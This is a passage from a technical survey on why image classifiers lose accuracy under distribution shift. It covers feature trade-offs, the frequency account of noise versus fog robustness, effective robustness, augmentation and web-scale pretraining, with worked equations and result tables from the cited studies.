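Averaging several models is a common response to this kind of ambiguity. Leo Breiman suggested it in 2001, when he named the existence of many good models the "Rashomon effect". D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, accepts that averaging makes results more stable but thinks it does not solve the basic problem. An average of models can do worse under shift than the best of them, as it does here. D'Amour would rather add information missing from the clean data, such as knowledge of the subject or explicit tests of the behaviour that matters.

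Nearly duplicate features are common in genetics, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. A genetic risk score usually includes one representative from each cluster of such variants. D'Amour and colleagues used data from mostly British volunteers to build 1,000 scores for eye pressure, each with different representatives. The scores were about equally accurate for other British volunteers, but their accuracy varied much more for people of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the scores' accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135.

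The features that predict an image's label are rarely duplicates, and even features that look completely different can predict it equally well on the training data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, constructed such a case from collages of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and a car or truck. In the training collages, all four tiles matched the label, so a classifier could use any of them. In each of four test sets, only one tile still matched and the other three were random.

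Standard training produced a classifier that relied only on the handwritten digit, and on only a few of its pixels. Its accuracy was 99.8% when the digit was the informative tile and about 50%, or chance, when any other tile was. The digit was the easiest tile to learn. Relying on all four tiles would also have been reasonable, but the digit alone brought the loss close to zero, so learning the others could reduce it only slightly further.

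Teney and colleagues then trained several networks together and penalised any two of them for responding to the same changes in the input. A second penalty kept the networks from relying on pixels changing in isolation, which never happens in real images. With eight networks and some further training, the best network for each test set reached 99.7% on digits, 90.9% on house numbers, 81.4% on clothing and 67.4% on vehicles, close to the 99.9%, 92.4%, 80.8% and 68.6% achieved by training directly on each tile. The training data therefore contained the necessary information, but nothing in standard training pushed the networks to use it.

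They found much the same in tissue images from hospitals, which a classifier must label as tumour or normal. They kept most of a trained network fixed and trained only new final layers, with the same penalties. The resulting classifiers varied widely in accuracy on images from hospitals outside the training set, and that accuracy did not correlate with accuracy at the training hospitals. The best classifier reached 82.5% at the test hospitals, compared with 68.4% for standard training. But the researchers picked it using labels from those hospitals, and the best classifier for one group of new hospitals was usually not the best for another. Fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals would have been enough to choose well, because accuracy on that sample had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the full test set.

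### A trade-off between two features

So far the choice between features has cost nothing on clean data. A small change to the linear example shows what happens when an engineer deliberately trains against one shift. Let the features now have independent noise:

$$x_1 = y + n_1,\quad \mathrm{Var}(n_1) = 1 \qquad\qquad x_2 = y + n_2,\quad \mathrm{Var}(n_2) = 0.25$$

Both features are informative, and $x_2$ is the more precise. To find the best weights, compare how likely an observed value $x$ is under the two labels. For a feature with noise variance $v$, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

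$$\frac{(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2}{2v} = \frac{2x}{v}$$

The noises are independent, so the logarithms for the two features add, and the best rule weights each feature in proportion to $1/v$. On clean data, the weights are $1/1 = 1$ and $1/0.25 = 4$.

The accuracy of any pair of weights follows from the distribution of the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. When $y = 1$, the score has mean $w_1 + w_2$ and variance $w_1^2v_1 + w_2^2v_2$, and the prediction is right if the score is positive. The case $y = -1$ is symmetrical. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

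$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1+w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2v_1 + w_2^2v_2}}\right)$$

For the clean classifier on clean data this is $\Phi(5/\sqrt{1 + 16\times 0.25}) = \Phi(2.236)$, or 98.7%.

Suppose the engineer expects extra noise of variance 4 on $x_2$ and trains on data with that noise. The variance of $x_2$ around the label is now $0.25 + 4 = 4.25$, so the best weights are 1 and $1/4.25 = 0.235$. Under the expected noise, the two classifiers compare as follows:

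$$\text{clean training: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{5}{\sqrt{1 + 16\times 4.25}}\right) = \Phi(0.602) = 72.6\%$$

$$\text{noise training: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.235}{\sqrt{1 + 0.235^2\times 4.25}}\right) = \Phi(1.111) = 86.7\%$$

Training on the noise has gained 14 points. But if the same noise hits $x_1$ instead, the variances become 5 and 0.25:

$$\text{clean training: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{5}{\sqrt{5 + 16\times 0.25}}\right) = \Phi(1.667) = 95.2\%$$

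$$\text{noise training: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.235}{\sqrt{5 + 0.235^2\times 0.25}}\right) = \Phi(0.552) = 70.9\%$$

The classifier trained on noise has put most of its weight on the feature that is now unreliable, and it loses 24 points. It is also less accurate on clean data, at $\Phi(1.235/\sqrt{1 + 0.235^2\times 0.25}) = \Phi(1.227)$, or 89.0%, because it makes little use of the better feature even when that feature is reliable. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the best weights for each condition.

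| Test condition | Clean training (1, 4) | Noise training (1, 0.235) | Best weights for the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra noise | 98.7% | 89.0% | 98.7% |
| Extra noise on $x_2$ | 72.6% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Extra noise on $x_1$ | 95.2% | 70.9% | 98.0% |

Each classifier is optimal for its training data, but the change in weights that improves its performance under one type of noise worsens it under the other. The example exaggerates the conflict because the noisy training set contained no clean examples and a linear rule must use the same two weights for every input. A neural network could in principle detect which feature is noisy in a given image and rely on the other.

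### Adversarial training and backgrounds

Adversarial training also moves weight between features, although it doesn't add noise to any particular one. For a linear classifier, the worst input change of length $\varepsilon$ lowers the score of the correct class by $\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$. For a given sum of weights, this penalty is smallest when the weights are equal, so adversarial training spreads the weight more evenly. In the two-feature example with $\varepsilon = 1$, the weights with the highest accuracy under attack are in a ratio of about 2 to 3, compared with 1 to 4 after clean training. Accuracy under attack rises from about 65% to 71%, but accuracy under noise on $x_1$ falls from 95.2% to 85.5% because the classifier now relies more on the weaker feature.

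Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied the same mechanism in linear regression. They divide the features into core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only correlate with the core ones in the training data. A photograph's background is a typical spurious feature. For a prediction $\langle X,\theta\rangle$ of a value $Y$, the worst squared error under attack is

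$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\bigl(Y - \langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\bigr)^2 = \bigl(|Y - \langle X,\theta\rangle| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\bigr)^2$$

Without an attack, the best weights on the spurious features are zero. Under attack, the model does better by using them, because the attacker then has to spread a limited total change over more features. This makes the model harder to attack but more vulnerable to a shift that breaks the correlation between spurious and core features. If the attack instead limits the change to each feature separately (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), the attacker can alter the spurious features without having to change the core features any less, and the model gains from using the spurious features only when they are large in scale.

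Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten for each kind of attack. In one test, they replaced the background of each photograph with either one from the same class or a random one. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$-trained networks lost more accuracy on random backgrounds than standard networks did, compared with only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained ones. At the largest attack budget, one $\ell_2$-trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy in relative terms, while a standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. In a second test, the networks distinguished land birds from water birds on mismatched backgrounds. All ten $\ell_2$-trained networks and six of the $\ell_\infty$-trained ones had larger accuracy gaps than the standard networks.

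The effect did not appear on every shift. On ObjectNet, where people photographed objects in their own homes, the adversarially trained networks did worse than their lower clean accuracy would predict. On ImageNet-C, accuracy stayed roughly in proportion to clean accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues expected this, because noise or blur affects object and background alike, so it doesn't break the link between them. But a gain on one corruption can offset a loss on another in the overall ImageNet-C score. Backgrounds also can't explain why adversarial training helps with noise and hurts with fog.

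### Coarse and fine detail

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains the conflict between robustness to noise and robustness to fog by the scale of detail each corruption affects. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark with different widths and directions. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and make up its broad shapes and shading. High-frequency waves change within a few pixels and make up edges and fine texture. Most of the energy in natural photographs is at low frequencies.

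Low and high frequencies each contain enough information to classify many images. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy was above 30% with only low frequencies left, when the pictures looked like blobs of colour, and above 50% with only high frequencies left, when they looked almost blank to a person. A network trained on ordinary photographs can therefore rely on either range or both, much like the classifiers of the collages.

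Yin and colleagues found the frequency of a corruption by subtracting the clean image from the corrupted one and measuring the frequencies in the difference. Gaussian noise has the same average energy at every frequency, so it is a high-frequency corruption compared with a natural photograph. Many kinds of blur also mainly affect high frequencies because they remove fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones.

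The arithmetic of the two-feature example also applies to images. Suppose that the coarse detail in an image has a typical strength of 10 and the fine detail a strength of 1, and add noise of variance 1 to both. If we rescale each signal to strength 1, the noise variance becomes 0.01 for the coarse detail and stays at 1 for the fine detail. Training with such noise should make a network rely less on fine detail and more on coarse detail. This helps against other corruptions of fine detail but hurts if fog obscures the coarse detail.

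A Fourier heat map tests which frequencies a network can tolerate disturbances in. For the small images of CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues made it as follows:

1. They chose one frequency and built the corresponding wave. In the notation of Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, simplified for an image of 32 by 32 pixels, its value at pixel $(x, y)$ is

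$$U_{x,y} = A\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(k_x x + k_y y)}{32} - \varphi\right)$$

With $k_x = 1$ and $k_y = 0$, the picture has one cycle of light and dark across it. With $k_x = 16$, every other column is light.

2. They scaled the wave to a fixed length of 4, which changes a typical pixel value by about $4/\sqrt{1{,}024} = 0.125$ on a scale from 0 to 1. They then added it to each colour channel of a test image, with a random sign.

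3. They did this to 1,000 test images, always with the same frequency, and recorded the network's error rate.

4. They coloured one cell of a grid according to that error rate and repeated the procedure for every other frequency, with the lowest frequencies at the centre of the grid.

The heat map of a standard network showed high error rates everywhere except at the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with Gaussian noise or adversarial examples had much lower error rates at high frequencies, but their region of low error at the centre of the map, where the frequencies are lowest, was smaller. Yin and colleagues confirmed this with noise of a fixed length restricted to a narrow range of frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

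Their accuracies on CIFAR-10-C follow the same pattern. Each figure in the table is an average over the five severities. For the last column, a filter removed the high frequencies from every training and test image.

| Test images | Standard | Gaussian noise training | Adversarial training | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
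| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 91.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 86.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |

The filter is the best evidence for the frequency account because it forces a network to rely on coarse detail without exposing it to noise. It produced gains and losses on the same types of corruption as noise training did, apart from motion blur. A filter that removes the lowest frequencies had the opposite effect on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast, but fell from 44.9% to 39.8% on Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, that filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, but by only 2 points on fog compared with 18 on impulse noise.

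Yin and colleagues drew a new noise strength between 0 and 0.1 at every training step, so their networks trained on weak noise as well as strong. The losses from noise training therefore can't be a case of overfitting to a single noise strength, the problem Kireev and colleagues described.

The most quoted figure for the trade-off comes from an earlier experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), where adversarial training cut accuracy on the severest contrast corruption in CIFAR-10-C from 85.66% to 55.29%. In the table above, adversarial training lowers accuracy by only 5 points on contrast and 9 on clean images. However, the table averages over all severities, and the two experiments can't have used the same standard network on the same images, because the standard network's average in the table is lower than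 its accuracy at the worst severity in the earlier experiment. The way images are stored can also change accuracy a great deal. Ford and colleagues' ImageNet network was 57% accurate on severe noise when they added the noise directly, but 10% accurate on the published image files, which contain slight compression artefacts. The effect of adversarial training is clearer on fog, where it lowers accuracy by 17 points even when averaged over severities.

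Contrast fits the frequency account less well than fog does. Lowering the contrast multiplies each pixel's difference from the image average by a constant below one, so it weakens coarse and fine detail in the same proportion. It counts as a low-frequency corruption only because images contain more coarse detail than fine detail. Another possible explanation is that training with noise teaches a network to ignore faint variations, which at low contrast include the object itself. None of these experiments distinguishes between the two explanations.

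### Training on the frequencies of fog

If frequency were the whole explanation, training on low-frequency noise should protect a network against fog. To test this, Yin and colleagues measured the typical strength of the fog corruption at each frequency and generated random noise with the same strengths, which they call fog noise. They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with this noise added.

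The network did worse on fog at every severity. Its accuracy was 90.9% on the mildest fog, compared with 96.1% for the standard network, and 46.3% on the most severe, compared with 74.3%. Yet its heat map had improved at low frequencies, where fog is strongest, which means the network had become more robust to single waves at those frequencies.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies because natural images have little energy there, but that it can't ignore low frequencies without losing most of the picture. In their filtering experiment, accuracy dropped much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones. This would explain why training on fog noise does not help much, and perhaps why it hurts, if the network lost useful coarse detail without gaining anything.

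Frequency statistics may also leave out too much. They include the average strength of each wave but not how the waves line up. Fog noise combines its waves at random, whereas in the fog corruption they line up to form patches of haze. Two corruptions can therefore have the same frequency statistics but produce different features in a network. Mintun and colleagues instead measured similarity in a network's features, which accounts for such differences.

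Soklaski and colleagues added waves of all frequencies to the image edits that AugMix uses for training. On CIFAR-10 with waves of length 2, this cut the error rate at the worst frequency from 83% to 15%, so the heat map showed low error almost everywhere. The average error on CIFAR-10-C also fell, from 10.9% to 9.9%. But on the most severe corruptions of the similar CIFAR-100-C, the network did worse than with ordinary AugMix on contrast (a low-frequency corruption) and impulse noise (a high-frequency one). Soklaski and colleagues ask how reliable the Fourier view is, and whether tolerance of single waves predicts tolerance of the corruptions that contain them.

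### Where the frequency account holds

The account works best for predicting which corruptions will reduce a network's accuracy, given the frequencies the network relies on. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, applied it to images in which texture matters more than shape, such as tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They removed one narrow range of frequencies at a time from the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. Networks with standard training relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which contain shading and camera effects, although finer detail was more informative.

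As the account predicts, even the mildest fog in the benchmark cut these networks' accuracy by as much as 70%, while mild Gaussian blur made little difference. Şirin and colleagues then removed the lowest frequencies from both training and test images. Accuracy improved by up to 40% under fog and up to 10% on clean images, but the results under blur were mixed, since the networks now relied on the fine detail that blur removes. In the two-feature example, standard training gives the best weights for clean data, so any change lowers clean accuracy. These networks had learned to rely on the easier feature instead of the better one, so a change could improve both clean accuracy and robustness to fog.

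Inferring a network's frequency preference from its training is less dependable. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DINOv2, a model that learns from unlabelled images, on shrunken pictures for the first three quarters of its training. Accuracy rose slightly on fog (from 47.1% to 48.2%) and on contrast (from 51.5% to 55.2%), but fell on Gaussian noise (from 32.1% to 29.6%). The gain on fog is unexpected, because shrinking removes fine detail and so might be expected to make the model rely on coarse detail, which would hurt it under fog. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model came to prefer high frequencies because they appeared late in training. But they infer this preference from the same accuracies it is supposed to explain, so the result illustrates the trade-off without testing its cause.

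Zhang and colleagues also found that training on noise does not always lower accuracy on fog. When they added Gaussian noise to only a square patch of each image, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 48.7% on Gaussian noise, from 38.4% to 40.2% on fog, and from 45.8% to 47.8% on contrast. The rest of each image stayed clean, so the model could still learn from fine detail. Rusak and colleagues left half of each batch clean, and their noise training also did little to lower accuracy under fog or low contrast. The large losses in the experiments of Yin and colleagues may therefore depend on adding noise to every part of every training image.

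Pushing a network directly towards low frequencies has had small effects in at least one recent test. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), a training penalty that did this raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 68.3% to 68.6%, but lowered it on fog from 70.8% to 68.8% and on contrast from 53.8% to 52.6%. The account predicts losses on these two corruptions, but a change of random seed could easily produce the 0.3-point average gain.

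The account also doesn't explain why adversarial training works against adversarial attacks. Adversarially trained networks rely more on low frequencies, but this reliance is more likely a side effect of the training than the source of its protection. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) filtered 30% or 50% of the training images to make networks rely on chosen frequencies, including very low ones, and none of those networks resisted attacks better than the baseline. Explanations that attribute robustness to a single preference have a mixed record. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cites large-scale evaluations by Gavrikov and Keuper in which several such assumptions failed.

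The account also allows robustness to improve at one end of the frequency spectrum without falling at the other. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, without its brightness and contrast edits, on CIFAR-10-C. Compared with standard training, it raised accuracy from 67.7% to 78.3% on shot noise, from 90.0% to 94.6% on fog and from 82.3% to 95.3% on contrast. Accuracy rose slightly on clean images and fell only on pixelation, by 2.5 points. However, the heat map still showed frequencies at which the network did worse than the standard one, and Yin and colleagues expected that finding such weaknesses would require new benchmarks.

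## Whether broader training removes specialisation

A network trained on one corruption often fails on another, so the natural remedy is broader training, with a better architecture, more varied augmentation or much more data. Each of these raises accuracy on at least some shifts. The stricter test is whether they help on shifts unlike any in the training set, and by more than a general improvement in the classifier would explain.

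### Better accuracy on clean data

Models that are more accurate on a standard test set also tend to be more accurate under some natural shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 pretrained ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including several natural shifts. One was ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Every model did worse on the new photographs, but among the 78 models with standard training, accuracy on the old test set predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly ($r^2 = 1.00$ after rounding). The fit was nearly as close for ObjectNet ($r^2 = 0.95$).

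A method that raises accuracy on shifted images may therefore have done nothing more than raise accuracy in general. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues fitted a line $\beta$ through the standard models, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a given clean accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\bigr)$$

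Suppose one model scores 80% on clean images and 75% on shifted ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. If the line predicts shifted accuracies of 70% and 80%, their effective robustness $\rho$ is +5 and −4 points, although the second model is slightly more accurate under the shift. A high $\rho$ alone therefore doesn't make a model useful. In a test that took the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than their counterparts with standard training.

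Most robustness training did little to help on natural shifts. Across the models with non-standard training, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The main exception was training on much more data, but even those gains were small. The best case used 300 million extra images and reduced the accuracy lost on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network trained on the same images did slightly worse on ImageNetV2 than the trend among standard models predicts.

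Taori and colleagues found this close link between clean and shifted accuracy across models ranging from AlexNet to networks some 30 points better. Clean accuracy did not predict accuracy on corruptions among the 50 ResNet-50s of D'Amour and colleagues because the models' clean accuracies differed by only about 0.1 points. Clean accuracy can therefore be used to tell a good model from a poor one, but not to predict which of two nearly equal models will cope better with a shift.

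The line also depends on which models are in the comparison. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that ordinary vision models and vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, fall on two separate lines. When the two families are pooled, the correlation drops to 0 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. The severity of a model's mistakes on clean images was a better predictor, with a correlation above 0.7 on every natural shift. (Mistaking one breed of dog for another is less severe than mistaking it for a truck.)

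Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, reversed the correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under shift. They trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which the geographic region was correlated with the label, and gave some of the images wrong labels. Among networks trained until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones, those with higher clean accuracy did worse under the shift. The correlation was positive when the labels were right, and positive but weaker when training with wrong labels ended before the network had memorised them.

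The mechanism is easiest to follow in a linear classifier. To memorise a wrong label, the classifier has to use something peculiar to that example, so it ends up with small weights on many irrelevant features. Suppose there are 1,000 such features, independent and with variance 1, and each has a weight of 0.01. On familiar data their contributions mostly cancel, changing the score by about $0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.32$. A shift that moves each feature by 0.1 against the correct class lowers the score by $1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1$. With 4,000 features the two figures are 0.63 and 4, because the harm under shift grows in proportion to the number of features, while the harm on familiar data grows only with its square root.

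A larger training set makes wrong labels more harmful under distribution shift, because it contains more of them to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear experiments, more data always raised clean accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy if some labels were wrong. Data scraped from the web often has wrong labels, so this matters for the largest collections, although the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy reverses only with full memorisation.

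Clean accuracy is also an unreliable guide to performance on a related task, detecting images unlike the training data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models and found that detection improved with clean accuracy up to the level of a standard ResNet-50 (a rank correlation of 0.38), then got very slightly worse as accuracy rose further (−0.08). Most of the models below that level had been through adversarial training, which lowers clean accuracy and also brings the logits closer together. The positive correlation may therefore be due to adversarial training rather than accuracy itself.

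### Varied augmentation and pretraining

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the view that robustness training doesn't help with natural shifts. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators were told to leave such pictures out. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50 unless it names another network.

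| Training | Error on clean photographs | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Pretraining on 10 times more labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| Standard, larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8% | 58.7% |

Varied augmentation cut the error by more than 10 points with almost no loss of accuracy on clean photographs, while augmentation with a single type of noise hardly helped. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and every method that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too.

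The gains did not extend to a different kind of shift. In a third test, networks identified types of business from Street View pictures of shop fronts. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures from North America had an error of 27.2% on new pictures from the same region, 28.6% on pictures from an older camera and 56.7% on pictures from France, where buildings and shop fronts look different. AugMix lowered the French error only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On a fashion dataset with changes in viewpoint, zoom and occlusion, no method did much better than its accuracy on familiar images would predict.

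The two groups disagree more about conclusions than about facts. Taori and colleagues also found high effective robustness, at 11.2 points, when they tested DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-R. Their correlation of 0.24 was for ImageNetV2, which consists of ordinary photographs. Renditions and blur alter texture, as many corruptions and augmentations do, but a shift to French architecture does not. Training on distorted images thus seems to help with a natural shift when the distortions and the shift change similar features.

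In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained over 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets to look for a method that worked best in general. Each image had several known attributes, such as shape and colour. The models had to predict one attribute, and the researchers used another to create the shift. If the label was shape, for example, the training data could have colour correlated with shape, very few red objects, or none. In the test data, all combinations of the two attributes were equally common.

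No method was best under every shift. When colour and shape were correlated, the best method was a generative network that redrew training images with an attribute changed. When some attribute values were rare, the best was pretraining on ImageNet. When values were missing, pretraining was best on the synthetic datasets, but not on tissue images from new hospitals or wildlife pictures from new cameras. Random colour changes were essential on two synthetic datasets but harmful on the tissue images. Wiles and colleagues argue that an augmentation helps if it imitates real variation in the images, and otherwise may waste the network's capacity.

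The results also depended on which attribute the classifier had to label. On one dataset of simple coloured shapes, every method was perfect at naming the colour of unseen shapes, but not at naming shapes in unseen colours.

Wiles and colleagues present their gains as a correction to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020). *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as any of the methods it tested that try to learn features common to several sources of training data. The correction is narrower than it sounds, because the large gains came mostly from pretraining and augmentation, and the methods that learn common features rarely did much better than simple augmentation.

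A larger comparison gives more reason for optimism about transfer. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test sets, using over 100,000 models. They combined shifts, so a network might face a misleading colour and an unfamiliar background at once. A method that helped with one shift tended to help with the others, including shifts it wasn't designed for. The table shows average accuracy for a ResNet18 and for four methods applied to it. GroupDRO gives more weight to groups of examples that the network does badly on, and IRM penalises features whose relation to the label varies within the training data. The real-world data are wildlife, satellite and tissue images.

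| Method | Controlled shifts, from scratch | Controlled shifts, pretrained | Real-world data, from scratch | Real-world data, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| AugMix | 69.0% | 83.2% | 52.0% | 68.1% |
| AutoAugment | 69.7% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 70.3% |
| GroupDRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

Pretraining gave the largest gain on the controlled shifts. Jeon and colleagues conclude that augmentation was the best approach overall, on both synthetic and real-world data. But on the real-world data, augmentation helped only pretrained networks, and all four of their augmentation methods scored below standard training when networks were trained from scratch.

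Augmentation raised accuracy even without a shift, so the gains that carry over come partly from a classifier that is better in general. Measuring effective robustness would subtract that part.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, did subtract it, although for language models. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned two families of models on one dataset, repeatedly measuring accuracy on that dataset and on seven others. For each of the seven, they fitted a curve that predicted its accuracy from accuracy on the familiar data, and kept the residual $e$, the amount by which the model did better or worse than predicted. They then correlated the residuals for every pair of unfamiliar datasets:

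$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \mathrm{corr}\bigl(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}\bigr)$$

A positive value means that when the model did unexpectedly well on dataset $d_1$, it tended to do so on $d_2$ too. Some pairs of datasets had strongly positive values and others had negative ones, and the same pair could change sign from one model to another. Neither larger models nor a different training set gave a clearer pattern. One model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7%, which is chance level, on another. Nobody has shown that image classifiers behave the same way, but the result is a reason to doubt that a gain on one shift is evidence of general robustness.

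### Web-scale data and unfamiliar distortions

Pretraining on enough images can make a distribution shift disappear. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a network pretrained on a billion Instagram images had an error of 24.2% on ImageNet-R, compared with 57.5% for the same architecture without that pretraining. But Instagram has many images of drawings, toys and tattoos, which ImageNet-R also contains, so they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was still a shift for that network. Li and colleagues built LAION-C because they had the same doubt about ImageNet-C.

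Its six distortions are the mosaics, images redrawn as bent vertical lines, images with horizontally displaced strips and colours, a checkerboard of light and dark squares, clutter made of geometric shapes, and clutter made of small patches of other photographs (the "stickers"). Each distortion has five strengths. Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people. The people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 classes.

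They also took a large vision transformer pretrained on two billion web images and fine-tuned it on about 336,000 training images with the same six distortions. The table compares its accuracy before and after fine-tuning with that of the best human observer and of EVA, the strongest model in their results without such fine-tuning.

| Distortion | Transformer before | Transformer after | EVA | Best human |
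|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 48.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 70.8% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 53.4% | 35.7% |
| None (clean images) | 99.8% | 99.2% | – | – |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the stickers by 43 points and lowered it on clean images by 0.6 points. A single network can therefore learn all six distortions, much as the networks of Geirhos and colleagues learned every distortion in their training mix. It is unknown whether the network also improved on a seventh distortion, because it trained on every distortion in the test. Testing this would require leaving one out of training, as Geirhos and colleagues did with the two kinds of noise.

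The results for models without fine-tuning are more encouraging. EVA averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, against 55.2% for the best human observer and 47.0% for the average one. In 2018, networks were far behind people on most distortions they hadn't trained on. Robustness to familiar corruptions also predicted robustness to these strange ones fairly well. Among 40 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between ImageNet-C and LAION-C was 0.66, so the two benchmarks put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. However, this correlation is not adjusted for clean accuracy.

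Part of EVA's lead may come from using the background. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that some models classify such images from the background. This works as long as the background fits the object, and Moayeri and colleagues broke that correlation by swapping backgrounds. The models' mistakes also overlapped only moderately with people's, which suggests that models and people rely on different features.

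Web-scale training did not guarantee a high score. Two mid-sized vision transformers had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 85.4% and 85.5%. The one that had learned from LAION's web images scored 36.4% on LAION-C, and the other, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, scored 47.1%. (They also cut images into patches of different sizes, so the data may not be the cause.)

The newest models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. Both are from 2024, and later models may well do better. Neither was more robust on every type of image. GPT-4o was 19 points ahead on the glitched images, while Gemini was 4 points ahead on the checkerboard and 7 on the geometric shapes.

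General-purpose models can also do well on artificial shifts but badly on specialised images. Jeon and colleagues tested seven vision-language models, including GPT-4o, without any training on the task. The models averaged 82% on the controlled shifts but 32% on the real-world data. On the tissue images, which have only two classes, GPT-4o scored 58%. A poorly worded instruction could lower scores by up to 37 points. Broad training data help most when they include images similar to those being classified, and few web pictures look like stained tissue under a microscope.

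### Combining two specialised networks

If a network can't be robust to everything, two networks might compensate for each other's weaknesses. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) combines one network that resists high-frequency corruptions such as noise with one that resists low-frequency corruptions such as fog. Both networks first train with AugMix and DeepAugment. The low-frequency specialist then trains on images with altered contrast, and the high-frequency specialist on images with Gaussian noise and blur.

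The high-frequency specialist also trains with a penalty on roughness in its first layer. That layer turns the image into a set of feature maps, grids of numbers that show where a simple pattern occurs. If $a_{r,c}$ is the value in row $r$ and column $c$ of a map, the penalty adds up the differences between neighbours:

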